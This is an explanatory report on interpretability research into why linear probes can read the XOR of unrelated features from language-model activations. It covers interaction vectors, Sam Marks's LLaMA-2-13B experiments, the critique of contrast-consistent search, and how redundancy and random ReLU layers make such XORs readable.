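# Redundancy in neural networks and the incidental computation of unused features

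## Features, linear probes, XOR and redundancy

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate vectors, which are lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what information those vectors hold and how the network uses it. One of its simplest tools is a linear classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the activations alone, such as whether a sentence contains the word "not" or whether the sentence is true. This works for many properties in large language models. In experiments on LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta, it also worked for combinations of properties that the model has no evident reason to compute, such as the exclusive or (XOR, written a⊕b) of two unrelated properties, which is true when exactly one of them holds.

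Researchers have offered two broad explanations for these combinations. Networks may hold many copies of the same information, and the nonlinear steps between layers could produce the combinations as a side effect of acting on all those copies at once. Or the combinations may help the network predict text, so training maintains them. Both explanations could be true of different combinations in the same network.

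### Activations, features and probes

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the path of that vector as a residual stream. The vector begins as an embedding of the token, and each component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. So the activation at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier components at that token.

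Attention heads carry information between tokens. A head takes a weighted average of vectors computed from the current token and the ones before it, with weights that depend on how well each of them matches the current one, and adds a linear transform of that average to the stream. MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron"; Jurafsky and Martin call them feedforward layers) work on each token separately. In the simplest version an MLP layer computes

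MLP(x) = ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂,

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The numbers between the two matrices are the layer's neurons. The original transformer had 2,048 of them in each MLP layer, for a residual stream of 512 dimensions.

Here, a feature is a property of the input that an observer can read from the activations, usually one that is either true or false. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats features as directions, so if two features are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ here are the features' vectors. A direction need not coincide with a neuron. In the residual stream, individual coordinates have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have the same model. Inside an MLP layer, the ReLU acts on each neuron separately,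 which does give the neurons a special status. The directions also don't have to be at right angles. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, and a network that uses this to represent more features than it has dimensions exhibits superposition. Superposition causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too.

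A linear probe takes an activation h, computes w·h + c, and outputs "true" if the result is positive. Researchers usually fit w and c by logistic regression and test the probe on held-out data. For example, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) fitted probes to a language model's activations at the full stop that ends a sentence, and recovered the sentence's subject, verb and object with high accuracy. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trained both linear and nonlinear probes to test whether a model encodes a word's base form and inflection linearly. Testing whether a network computes the XOR of two features, a and b, requires a linear probe. A nonlinear probe could detect a and b separately and compute a⊕b itself, so its success would not be evidence that the network had computed a⊕b.

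Unlike probing, which leaves the network unchanged, ablation removes or neutralises some part of it, for instance by fixing a neuron at zero or at its average value. The experimenter then looks at what changes.

### Two features on a square

Suppose a network represents two features, a and b, along perpendicular directions, and each feature is 1 when true and 0 when false. The four possible cases are then the corners of a square, and a linear probe divides the square with a straight line. The line a + b = 1.5 separates the corner where both features are true from the other three, so it computes AND. The line a + b = 0.5 separates the corner where both are false, so it computes OR. A linear probe can therefore read AND and OR from this representation without any further computation by the network.

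XOR is true at two opposite corners of the unit square and false at the other two, and no line separates the true corners from the false ones. Suppose a linear probe computes the score s(x, y) = w₁x + w₂y + c. Then s(0,0) + s(1,1) and s(1,0) + s(0,1) both equal w₁ + w₂ + 2c. But to compute XOR, the probe must give negative scores to the first pair and positive scores to the second, so the two sums cannot be equal. *Chapter 8* of a university textbook on neural networks gives a geometric version of this argument. The segment joining the two false corners crosses the segment joining the two true ones at (½, ½), so that point would have to lie on both sides of the line. A line can separate every Boolean function of two variables except XOR and its negation, which is fourteen of the sixteen.

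A linear probe can compute the XOR of x and y once we add a third coordinate, z = x + y − 2xy. This coordinate is 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1, and 0 otherwise.

| a | b | AND | OR | XOR | On the square | With the third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |

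The four points now occupy alternate corners of a cube, and the plane z = ½ separates XOR. A plane can now separate any of the sixteen functions.

The XOR of a and a⊕b is b, so any two of the three features yield the third, and logic alone doesn't determine which one is the combination. This report calls a and b basic features and a Boolean function of them, such as a⊕b, a derived feature, but which features are basic in a real network is an empirical question. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%. Colour is the XOR of ownership and the side to move. A person looking at the board would surely call colour the basic feature,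 but ownership was the better candidate in this network.

### The interaction vector

Real activations scatter around the corners, so let p₁₀ stand for the mean activation over inputs where a is true and b false, and likewise for the other three cases. The interaction vector is

Δ = p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀.

Δ = (p₁₁ − p₀₁) − (p₁₀ − p₀₀) is the change that b makes to the effect of a. If the features add, so that switching on a always contributes u and switching on b always contributes v, then Δ = (u + v) − u − v = 0, and the arrangement is the square. This is useful because a decoder that learned to tell circles from triangles on red examples also works on blue ones without retraining, as *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* illustrates.

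No linear operation can produce an interaction from features that add. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) compared linear and nonlinear networks on an artificial language with a planted interaction. The linear networks could not encode the interaction at any width, while the nonlinear ones encoded more of it when their hidden layer was wider. A single ReLU neuron can produce an interaction. If its input is a + b − 1, its output is 1 when both features are true and 0 in the other three cases, so it contributes 1 to Δ along its output direction.

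How much interaction does a probe need? Write dₐ for the average effect of switching a on, taken over the two values of b, and d_b for the average effect of b. Since ab = (a + b − a⊕b)/2 for features worth 0 or 1, the four means obey

p_ab = p₀₀ + a·dₐ + b·d_b − ½(a⊕b)Δ.

Let Δ⊥ be the component of Δ orthogonal to both dₐ and d_b. Along Δ⊥ the terms in a and b vanish and only the XOR term remains, so the two XOR classes lie |Δ⊥|/2 apart. On the cube, Δ is (0, 0, −2) and the gap is 1. Any nonzero Δ⊥ therefore makes the XOR of the four means linearly separable. An interaction that lies wholly in the span of dₐ and d_b must be much larger to make XOR separable, for example large enough to move the "both true" corner back past the line that joins the two "exactly one" corners.

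The margin, the distance from the dividing plane to the nearest mean, is |Δ⊥|/4 when the plane is placed halfway. If the scatter along Δ⊥ is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a probe is right about 84% of the time when the margin equals σ and 97.7% of the time when it equals 2σ. Near-perfect XOR accuracy therefore requires an interaction that is large relative to the scatter, though it may still be small relative to the basic features.

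A probe also needs large weights to read a small component. In a toy network built to study how networks compute ANDs, *Compressed Computation* (2025) found that reading a basic feature required coefficients no larger than 4 on the outputs of the neuron classes, while reading the XOR required one above 13. Standard fitting methods penalise large weights, so a probe that could use either direction will tend towards the basic one. A related term for a feature's strength is salience, the variance of the activations along its direction.

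A ratio is easier to compare across models than a length. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) codes the features as ±1 and writes each mean as μ + aA + bB + abI, which makes I a quarter of Δ. It reports |I|² as a fraction of |A|² + |B|² + |I|², which is 0 for the square and one third for the cube. In language models, the fraction for entity binding (keeping track of which property belongs to which entity) rose from 9–22% in shallow layers to 49–82% in middle ones. For syntax, it stayed below 10% at every depth sampled. Interactions in trained networks can evidently range from slight to dominant, so knowing that Δ is not zero is of little use without knowing its relative size.

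### Two baselines for XOR

Suppose the four cases are equally common and the activations form a square, with no interaction between the features. A linear probe for XOR can then reach at most 75% accuracy, for example with the OR rule, which is right in three of the four cases. Logistic regression does not find this rule because it minimises cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, and linearity makes the OR rule's one mistake a confident one. If the score is −t where both features are false and t where exactly one is true, it must be 3t where both are true. To first order in t, the decrease in cross-entropy from the three correct cases cancels the increase from the fourth, and the higher-order terms increase the total. Cross-entropy is therefore lowest at t = 0, where all four cases get the same score.

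*LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, proves that if two classes have the same mean activation, no linear predictor beats a constant on any loss that is convex in the prediction, so zero weights are optimal. On the square, both XOR classes have their mean at the centre, (½, ½), so the fitted probe assigns a probability of one half to every point and scores about 50%. In a finite sample the four counts are rarely exactly equal, which leaves small nonzero weights and an accuracy that can be above or below 50%. The theorem does not rule out the linear rule that scores 75%, because accuracy is not a convex loss.

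With real activations and balanced data, the means of the two XOR classes differ by Δ/2, where Δ is the interaction vector, so the 50% baseline holds precisely when Δ is zero. The converse half of the theorem in *LEACE* implies that any nonzero Δ gives a linear probe at least a slight edge in cross-entropy. For balanced data, 75% is a safer baseline, because no linear probe can exceed it when the features are additive and the scatter is the same in all four cases. Both baselines can fail on unbalanced data. The class means can then differ even when Δ is zero, and a linear probe that gets only the rarest case wrong scores more than 75%. For example, if both features are true in a tenth of the inputs, the OR rule scores 90%.

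### Readable, used, incidental, intentional

A feature is readable, or decodable, when a linear probe predicts it well on held-out data. It is used when altering it inside the network changes later computation or output in the way the feature's meaning predicts. Lee and colleagues also distinguish forming a representation from using it, and require claims about either to specify the model, layer, feature and data. As *LEACE* points out, a network's output can depend on a concept only if its activations carry information about that concept, but activations may also carry any amount of information that nothing downstream uses.

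A feature's computation is incidental if the feature becomes readable as a side effect, with no training pressure to keep it, and intentional if later computation uses the feature and training rewards that use. "Intentional" does not imply that the network has intentions. An XOR that is a by-product of some other, useful computation is still incidental if nothing uses the XOR itself.

A linear probe can decode a feature equally well whether the feature arises from random mixing or from learning. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from 376 neurons in two macaques as the animals learned that the XOR of a colour and a shape predicted a reward. At the start of training, the neurons had randomly mixed tuning, and a linear decoder could decode colour, shape and XOR. By the end, the colour and shape signals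 had faded and the neurons' tuning had reorganised around the XOR, but the accuracy of XOR decoding had not improved.

### Redundancy

Redundancy means that several parts of a network carry the same information, so that it can lose some of them without losing the information. The parts in question vary:

- Redundancy among neurons: many neurons in one layer respond to the same feature.
- Redundancy among directions: probes can read the feature along several separate directions of one activation vector, whichever neurons those directions involve.
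- Redundancy among components: several attention heads or MLP layers each supply the feature, or do the same job with it.
- Redundancy among layers: neighbouring layers make such similar contributions that the network tolerates the removal of one.

A network can have one kind of redundancy without another. For example, a single attention head could write a feature into the residual stream along a direction that thousands of neurons then respond to, so the feature would be redundant across neurons but have only one source. Redundancy, in which one feature takes up many dimensions, also differs from superposition, in which many features share a few dimensions, though a network can have both at once.

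Redundancy complicates ablation, because removing one copy of a used feature may change nothing while other copies remain. Behaviour can also partly survive an ablation through self-repair, in which the contributions of other components change in response. Unlike a duplicate, which performed the same function all along, a component involved in self-repair may have contributed little before the ablation.

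## The experiments that found XORs of unrelated features in a language model

In January 2024, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks ran experiments to disprove a suggestion that language models often make the XOR of two features readable even when the models have no obvious use for it, but the results supported the suggestion. The suggestion had come up in a discussion of a Google DeepMind paper about probes meant to extract a model's knowledge without labelled examples.

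### A probe that needs an XOR

The paper criticised a method named contrast-consistent search (CCS). An experimenter who uses CCS turns each question into a contrast pair, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations on both texts. A linear probe followed by a squashing function then gives each text a value between 0 and 1. Write p(x⁺) for the value of the "Yes" text and p(x⁻) for the value of the "No" text. Training minimises, over all the questions, the sum of

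[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two values add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second pushes the smaller value towards 0, so the probe can't just make the first term zero by outputting one half for everything. The method's inventors hoped that few features other than the model's knowledge would behave this way.

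In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that every true-or-false property of the questions can behave this way. Let h be any such property, such as whether the question is about animals, and set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Both terms of the loss are then zero. CCS takes the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) as its answer to the question, which equals h.

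As a function of a single text, this probe computes an XOR. It outputs h on texts that end in "Yes" and the opposite of h on texts that end in "No", which is the XOR of h and "ends in No". The proof establishes that such a function exists, but a linear probe can compute it from a real model's activations only if the XOR is readable there. The intended use of CCS has the same requirement, because the sentence "the sentiment of this example is positive" is true when the label word agrees with the review, and its truth is therefore the negation of an XOR.

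In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half, using the same word for both texts of a pair. CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods had predicted the reviews' sentiment well on the original prompts, but their accuracy fell to chance (50%) with the extra words. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

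Marks found this hard to believe. A probe that only detects "Banana" gives both texts of a pair the same value, 0 or 1, so the first term of the loss takes its largest value, 1, and training should avoid such a probe. A probe that computed the XOR of "ends in Banana" and the label word would have a low loss, but CCS seems to rule that out. Before training, it subtracts the mean activation of all the "positive" texts from each "positive" text's activation, and does the same for the "negative" ones. After that, no linear probe should be able to detect the label word, so it was unclear how one could detect the label word's XOR with something else.

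### What Shah claimed

Rohin Shah, one of the DeepMind paper's authors, replied that the subtraction removes the label word but leaves the XOR, because the model represents the XOR along a separate, nearly perpendicular direction. The formula for the four means in the previous section confirms that this is possible. Let a stand for "Banana" and b for the label word, and suppose the four cases are equally common. Subtracting from each activation the mean for its value of b turns the four means into

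(a − ½)dₐ + ¼Δ when a and b are equal, and (a − ½)dₐ − ¼Δ when they differ.

The subtraction removes d_b, the effect of b on its own, and leaves the XOR term as large as before. If Δ and dₐ point in different directions, the four means now form a parallelogram with a along one axis and a⊕b along the other. The subtraction has thus exchanged the roles of b and a⊕b, and a linear probe can no longer read b because it is the XOR of the other two.

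The algebra works only if Δ is nonzero, and whether that was true in Chinchilla was an empirical question. Shah said the team had seen the structure in plots that were not in the paper, but no longer remembered whether they came from the banana-and-shed prompts or a similar experiment. To explain why a model would have this structure, Shah pointed out that a network with separate directions for a, b and a⊕b can read every Boolean function of a and b linearly, as on the cube, which might be useful to later layers.

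Marks and later readers discussed a stronger version of the suggestion than Shah had made. Shah explicitly declined to claim that models always represent the XOR of two features they represent. Using three dimensions for two features might sometimes not be worthwhile, in which case a model would use only two. Boolean combinations might seldom help in general but help a great deal when a statement is followed by "Yes" or "No", because whether the answer is correct depends on such a combination. Shah guessed that XORs would also appear in other natural contexts, but labelled this speculation.

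Marks tested the claim of "representation of arbitrary XORs", which in its strongest form is that whenever a language model linearly represents features a and b, it also linearly represents a⊕b. Marks counted a feature as linearly represented if an accurate linear probe for it exists, so the claim concerns which features can be read from the model, and the experiments could not determine which ones the model uses.

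Marks thought this claim very unlikely. It seemed to imply that probes should fail as soon as the test data differ from the training data, but they often don't. It also implies an enormous number of features. If the claim covers a and b⊕c, it also covers a⊕b⊕c, and by the same reasoning N basic features give 2ᴺ − 1 readable ones, counting the basic features.

A mathematical argument in the replies to Marks limits how many features can have all of their XORs linearly readable. Suppose N features can take every combination of values, and linear probes on d-dimensional activations read all of their XORs without error. Forster's theorem about matrices of plus and minus signs then implies that d + 1 is at least 2^(N/2). The model that Marks studied has 5,120 dimensions, which allows at most 24 features. The limit isn't strict in practice, because real features don't occur in every combination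 and a probe can be useful with some errors. Still, a model that represents thousands of features surely can't have all of their XORs readable. XORs of only two features need far fewer dimensions. Even if every feature and every pairwise XOR had its own perpendicular direction, 5,120 dimensions would hold 100 features and their 4,950 pairwise XORs, and superposition could fit in more.

### The experiments on LLaMA-2

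Marks used LLaMA-2-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, and two existing datasets. One contains 1,500 statements that a city is in some country, about half of them true, and the other contains their negations. Marks put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest, and gave each negation the same name as the statement it negates. This produced three basic features: has_alice (the text starts with "Alice"), has_not (it contains "not") and label (the statement is true).

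| Name | Statement | has_alice | has_not | label | has_alice ⊕ has_not | has_not ⊕ label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | The city of Calgary is in Canada. | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob | The city of Chicago is not in the United States. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Alice | The city of Tijuana is in the United Arab Emirates. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alice | The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

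Of the two XORs in the table, has_not⊕label (the last column) is the less surprising one to find. It is 1 when the city really is in the country that the statement mentions, whether the statement affirms or denies it. That is useful for judging such statements, so a model would be expected to compute it, and finding it readable is weak evidence about arbitrary XORs. Marks chose has_alice⊕has_not because it has no evident meaning, and most of the argument depends on it and on similar pairs.

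The probes read the residual stream at layer 14, at the final token, which is always a full stop, so the token's identity could not help them. Marks fitted the probes by logistic regression on 80% of each dataset, 2,400 texts in all, and tested them on the other 600. With more dimensions than training texts, a linear classifier can almost always fit the training set whatever the labels are, so only accuracy on the held-out texts is informative.

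On those texts, linear probes recovered the three basic features and also recovered the XORs with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, including has_alice⊕has_not. Accuracy on that XOR was far above the 75% baseline, so LLaMA-2-13B must contain an interaction between has_alice and has_not that is large compared with the scatter of the activations.

Marks then repeated the subtraction step of CCS, removing the statements' mean from each statement and the negations' mean from each negation. A linear probe could no longer read has_not, but probes for has_alice⊕has_not and has_not⊕label still reached good accuracy, as they must if Shah's account of the banana-and-shed result is correct. Marks used a different model from DeepMind's Chinchilla, so the experiment shows that the mechanism can operate in a large language model and makes it a likely explanation for the Chinchilla result.

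In one of two variations on the experiment, Marks moved the name to the end of the text and read the activations at the name itself. In the other, the texts consisted of random output from a LLaMA model, followed by "true" or "false" and then by "banana" or "shed", and the features were has_true and has_banana. XOR probes were again perfect or very nearly perfect. The second variation is more informative because such texts must be extremely rare in the model's training data and it's hard to think of anything that the XOR of those two words would help predict. However, all of these features are the presence or absence of a particular word at the start or near the end of a text. The only more abstract feature in the main experiment is label, and its combination with has_not has an obvious use.

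### The control with shuffled weights

One explanation does not depend on training. A transformer applies many nonlinear layers in sequence, producing activations with thousands of dimensions. Perhaps any such process leaves some direction along which the XOR of two inputs happens to be readable. If so, a network of the same shape with meaningless weights should also have readable XORs.

Marks made such a network by shuffling the entries of each weight array in LLaMA-2-13B along the last dimension. This destroys what the model learned but keeps the overall statistics of its weights, which fresh random weights would not. Probes could still recover has_alice and has_not from the shuffled network, which is unsurprising because the token for "Alice" has the same embedding every time it occurs, even after shuffling. Probes could not recover label, which requires knowledge of geography, and the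 probe for has_alice⊕has_not did not beat the 75% baseline.

Marks concluded that high dimension and chance do not explain the XORs in the trained model. The shuffled network's 75% score counts against the simplest version of that explanation, but it does not rule out an interaction. If the scatter were normally distributed, a probe relying only on a weak interaction, with a margin of about 0.67 standard deviations, would also score 75%. The shuffled network may therefore contain a small XOR component that the test could not detect.

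Besides any machinery that training might have built specifically to compute XORs, the shuffling also destroyed two other possible sources of readable XORs. One is redundancy, since a trained network may hold many copies of a feature. Fabien Roger reported in reply that random layers made XORs readable in a toy experiment when their inputs were highly redundant. The other is the useful computation that training produces, which could yield XORs as a by-product. The control therefore shows that training matters to the readability of this XOR, but it doesn't show whether training rewarded the XOR itself or only something that produces it.

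### Doubts about the data, and attempts to repeat the result

Readers noticed that some accuracies for the shuffled network were below 50%. A probe that has learned nothing should score about 50% on balanced data, so an accuracy well below that indicates a problem. Marks traced it to how the data were balanced. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false. If a random split puts most of the true ones in the training set, most of the false ones end up in the test set. A probe with no better information learns to treat "India" as a sign of truth, so it misclassifies most of the India statements in the test set.

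Pairing statements with their negations makes this worse. The two members of a pair share almost all their words but have opposite truth values, so if one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe that relies on the words will tend to misclassify the second. The same problem affects has_alice⊕has_not, which also takes opposite values within every pair because the two statements contain the same name and differ in "not". This flaw tends to lower accuracy, so it can't explain the nearly perfect XOR probes on the trained model. But it may have lowered the shuffled network's XOR score, which the control depends on.

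In response, Marks ran the probes again on 10,000 new texts, mainly to check that accuracies far below 50% would disappear with a larger dataset. Each text consisted of random text from LLaMA-13B, then either the model's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely one, then "true" or "false", then "banana" or "shed". The rerun is less convincing as a repeat of the control, because a test of an XOR is only fair when both basic features are readable, and probes did badly on has_true. Marks attributed this to reading the activations at the last token, when "true" or "false" was the token before it. Marks added that a proper follow-up would need features that a linear probe can clearly read and that do not depend on single tokens.

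Another researcher tried the experiment on an unnamed internal model, using 100,000 Amazon reviews. One feature was again "Alice" versus "Bob", but the other was the review's sentiment instead of truth. Probes for the basic features scored above 90%, while probes for their XOR scored at most 75%, depending on the layer. The researcher called the results preliminary and said the setting was not exactly comparable.

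The XOR did not beat the baseline here, so the result apparently failed to replicate, but the basic features were also noisier than in the city data. If a probe is right about each feature 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, then combining its two answers gives the right XOR only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. The shortfall against that standard is fairly small. It could still be real because, as one reader suggested, XORs might be easy to read only when the texts are short, simple and similar in form, as the statements about cities are. Varying the length and diversity of the texts while keeping the model fixed would settle this, but nobody seems to have done it.

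Results were weaker still for Pythia-70m, a much smaller model with 70 million parameters. Its developers released copies from many stages of training, and researchers who looked for XORs in them found an accuracy above 75% only in the last layer of the copy from training step 16,000. This could plausibly be noise, since it was only one of many combinations of layer and training step. If the result is genuine, it is odd that further training removed the XOR, and the idea that XORs simply accumulate as a model learns more is not enough to explain it.

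These results support the claim that, in one model with 13 billion parameters, the XORs of several pairs of simple features can be read with nearly perfect accuracy, and that some of those XORs have no apparent use. It is much less certain how common this is in other models. No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiments on a language model from 2025 or 2026. *Compressed Computation* begins its discussion of XORs with the finding, but explains it with a toy network and does not retest it on a language model. *Shared relations, specific choices* measured interactions in language models in 2026, but for entity binding and syntax, where combining the features is useful.

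### Incidental and utility explanations

After seeing Marks's results, Shah sorted the possible explanations into two classes. In incidental explanations, XORs of basic features become readable as a side effect of high-dimensional geometry and of how training works. In utility explanations, training pushes the network to represent the XORs because later layers often benefit from logical operations on true-or-false features. The two classes correspond to incidental and intentional computation as defined in the previous section.

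Both classes of explanation have an answer to the counting argument. Shah expected an incidental XOR to become weaker as it involves more basic features, and called this the decay postulate. A side effect strong enough to make a⊕b readable might then be too weak for a⊕b⊕c, which would leave roughly N²/2 readable XORs out of the 2ᴺ possible ones. On a utility explanation, XORs of three or more features are much less useful than XORs of two, so the network never learns to compute them. Both classes also predict that basic features should be more salient than derived ones. Incidental explanations predict this because side effects are weak, and utility explanations because training devotes more of the network's limited resources to whatever reduces its errors most. Finding that high-order XORs are missing, or that XORs are faint, therefore doesn't help decide between the two classes.

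Marks objected to the utility explanation because the XORs in the experiments had no apparent use. If they exist because XORs are useful in general, the network would have to have learned a procedure for computing many of them before it is clear which ones a given text will require. But a procedure that combines every pair of features it finds would also combine XORs with other features. Marks argued that the network would need some internal way to mark which features are basic to stop at pairs.

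Shah doubted that anyone can tell which features help to predict the next word. For example, taking the XOR of a claim with has_not is how one would work out the effect of negation. A network might therefore combine has_not with everything and use only some of the results. The network would not need to mark which features are basic, and it would produce XORs of three features only if it combined has_not with an existing XOR. Marks accepted this as a sensible hypothesis for has_alice⊕has_not, which made has_true⊕has_banana the better example of a useless XOR.

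The has_not hypothesis falls between the two classes. Training would favor a general operation that combines features with "not", but the combination of "not" with "Alice" might never affect the output. By the definitions used here, that XOR would then be incidental, even though the operation that produces it is useful. Classifying a readable XOR therefore requires checking whether anything later in the network responds to the XOR itself, even when the neurons that compute it are known to do something useful.

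Marks saw a problem with the incidental class too, since some XORs are as prominent as basic features. In a contrast pair, for example, the truth of the text is formally an XOR of the label word and a property of the question. A model might well represent truth strongly, and a weak side effect would not explain that. Shah answered that incidental explanations only have to cover the XORs that utility does not explain. Shah expected both explanations to be true to some extent, with training strengthening the combinations that the network uses and the rest appearing as by-products. Marks had expected neither mechanism to produce many XORs, and wanted to know which one had produced so many and why.

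## How redundant features and random nonlinear layers make XORs readable

Roger's toy experiment used an untrained network, so any XOR that became readable in it had to be incidental. The inputs were vectors of +1s and −1s, and each entry counted as a feature. Roger passed them through ten MLP layers with random weights and ReLU neurons. Each layer had a skip connection, which adds the layer's input to its output, as in a transformer's residual stream. XORs were readable when the input consisted of many copies of a shorter vector, so that every feature appeared many times, but not when each feature appeared only once.

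Roger described these outcomes without giving accuracies, and noted that features in transformers are often redundant, though maybe not enough for this effect. To judge whether they are redundant enough, we need to know why copies matter and how many are needed.

### What copying changes

When features are coded as ±1, the product ab is −1 if exactly one of a and b is true and +1 otherwise, so reading a⊕b means reading the sign of ab. Similarly, the XOR of k features is their product, up to a sign.

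Suppose there are n features and m copies of each, so the input has d = nm entries. Copying the features doesn't let a linear probe compute anything new. The probe can give each copy of a feature its own weight, but all the copies have the same value, so only the sum of those weights matters. A linear probe on just the n original features could therefore compute the same thing, and no such probe can compute an XOR. In a real network, copies might help a probe by averaging out noise, but Roger's features had no noise.

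Copying features doesn't change what a typical neuron computes. A first-layer neuron receives a weighted sum of all d entries. If the weights are independent and normally distributed with variance 1/d, the m weights on the copies of a add up to a single effective weight with variance m/d = 1/n. The weighted sum would have the same distribution if the neuron received each feature only once, through weights of variance 1/n.

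Copies change how many dimensions the network has for each distinct feature. A network of width d with n distinct features has d = n if there are no copies, and d = mn if there are m copies of each feature. At a fixed width, more copies mean fewer distinct features, and so more neurons and dimensions for each.

This also means the copies need not be literal duplicates. Making m copies of each feature places the same 2ⁿ points in a larger space, √m times further apart. Normally distributed weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so the random layers would work the same way if each of the n features had a single direction and √m times the strength. The mechanism requires a wide network whose activations vary along only a few directions, and duplicating features is one way to get that.

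### How a random ReLU produces a product

Write the input of a first-layer neuron as αa + βb + s, where s is the contribution of all the other features. With many features, s is roughly normal, with some standard deviation σ. Let g(t) be the neuron's average output when a and b together contribute t. The coefficient of ab in its output is then

¼[g(α + β) − g(α − β) − g(β − α) + g(−α − β)] ≈ αβ·g″(0) = αβ/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.4αβ/σ.

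The approximation holds when α and β are small. The interaction comes from inputs where s puts the neuron close to its threshold, so that a can determine whether the neuron is on and therefore whether b affects its output. For another activation function, that function's average curvature replaces the factor 0.4/σ.

With n equally strong features, α and β are about 1/√n in size and σ is about 1. The coefficient of ab is then about 0.4/n, while the coefficient of a is α/2, or about 0.5/√n. The coefficient of ab is therefore about 0.8/√n times that of a, or roughly a quarter as large with ten features and a twelfth as large with a hundred.

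One neuron is no use to a probe, because its output contains a similar term for every other pair of features. But α and β differ from neuron to neuron, and a probe can weight each neuron by its own value of αβ. The ab terms then all add up, while the terms for other pairs have random signs and mostly cancel. With N neurons, the total for ab grows in proportion to N and the leftover from the other pairs only in proportion to √N. Since there are about n²/2 other pairs, the ratio of the two is

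√(2N)/n,

which reaches 1 when N is about n²/2. The basic features interfere as well, but a fitted probe can cancel them, which uses up only n of its weights.

A probe on the residual stream takes d mixtures of the neurons as input, rather than the neurons themselves, so if the layers have at least d neurons, d replaces N in this formula.

### How many copies it takes

A counting argument gives the same threshold. It is a derivation from Roger's setup and not something Roger reported.

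Suppose all 2ⁿ combinations of the features are equally common. Each set of features has a product, which is the constant 1 for the empty set, and these 2ⁿ products are uncorrelated with each other. The best linear readout of the activations can reproduce some fraction of each product, measured by squared error. A linear readout has d weights and an offset, so the functions it can compute form a space of at most d + 1 dimensions. Each fraction is the squared length of a product's projection onto that space, and the fractions add up to at most d + 1.

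To reproduce the constant, the n features and all the pairwise products in full, the total must be at least

1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 ≈ n²/2.

Since d = nm, each feature needs about n/2 copies. Adding layers does not help, because the probe still reads only d numbers.

For n = 10, there are 56 functions: the constant, the ten features and 45 XORs. Without copies, the network is 10 entries wide and the fractions add up to at most 11. If the constant and the ten features remain fully readable, they use all 11 and leave nothing for the XORs, which accounts for Roger's negative result. With ten copies of each feature, the network is 100 entries wide and the fractions can add up to 101, which is enough for all 56 functions.

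Having room makes XORs readable only if a random layer fills much of it with products of pairs of features, rather than products of many. When a ReLU's input is normal with mean zero, about 73% of the variance of its output is linear in that input, about 23% comes from pairwise products, and only about 3% is of higher order. Pairwise products therefore take up most of the room that the basic features leave.

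LLaMA-2-13B's residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, enough for all the pairwise XORs of about 100 independently varying features. By this estimate, each feature would need the equivalent of 51 copies. Language models surely represent far more than 100 features, but the estimate is less restrictive than it looks.

A feature that doesn't vary in the dataset adds the same amount to a neuron's input every time, so it acts like a bias and uses no capacity. Marks's statements about cities all have nearly the same form, and most of what LLaMA-2-13B can represent (whether a text is in French, say, or contains computer code) is constant across them. The cities and countries do vary, but there are still far fewer independently varying features than in a random sample of the internet. The estimate therefore predicts that XORs should be harder to read on more varied texts. The weaker result on Amazon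 reviews fits this, although noisier basic features could also explain it.

Sparse features also relax the limit. The count assumes that every product varies on every input. If features are 1 when present and 0 otherwise, and only s of them are present in a given text, at most about s²/2 products are nonzero. The other pairs cannot interfere with the probe on that text, however many there are.

Features also differ in strength. Let α² and β² now be the shares of a neuron's input variance that come from a and b. The ratio of the ab signal to the interference is then about √(2d)·|αβ|, which reduces to the earlier formula when every share is 1/n. So if a and b each contribute a tenth of the variance, their XOR is about as readable as it would be in a network with ten features, even if thousands of fainter features share the rest. On this account, very salient features should have readable XORs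 with more features than faint ones do, as one reader predicted in the discussion of Marks's results.

### Random-feature theory

Learning theorists have studied almost the same setup under the name of random features. In a random-features model, the weights into a layer of neurons are random and fixed, and training fits only a linear readout of the layer. A linear probe on a random layer is such a readout.

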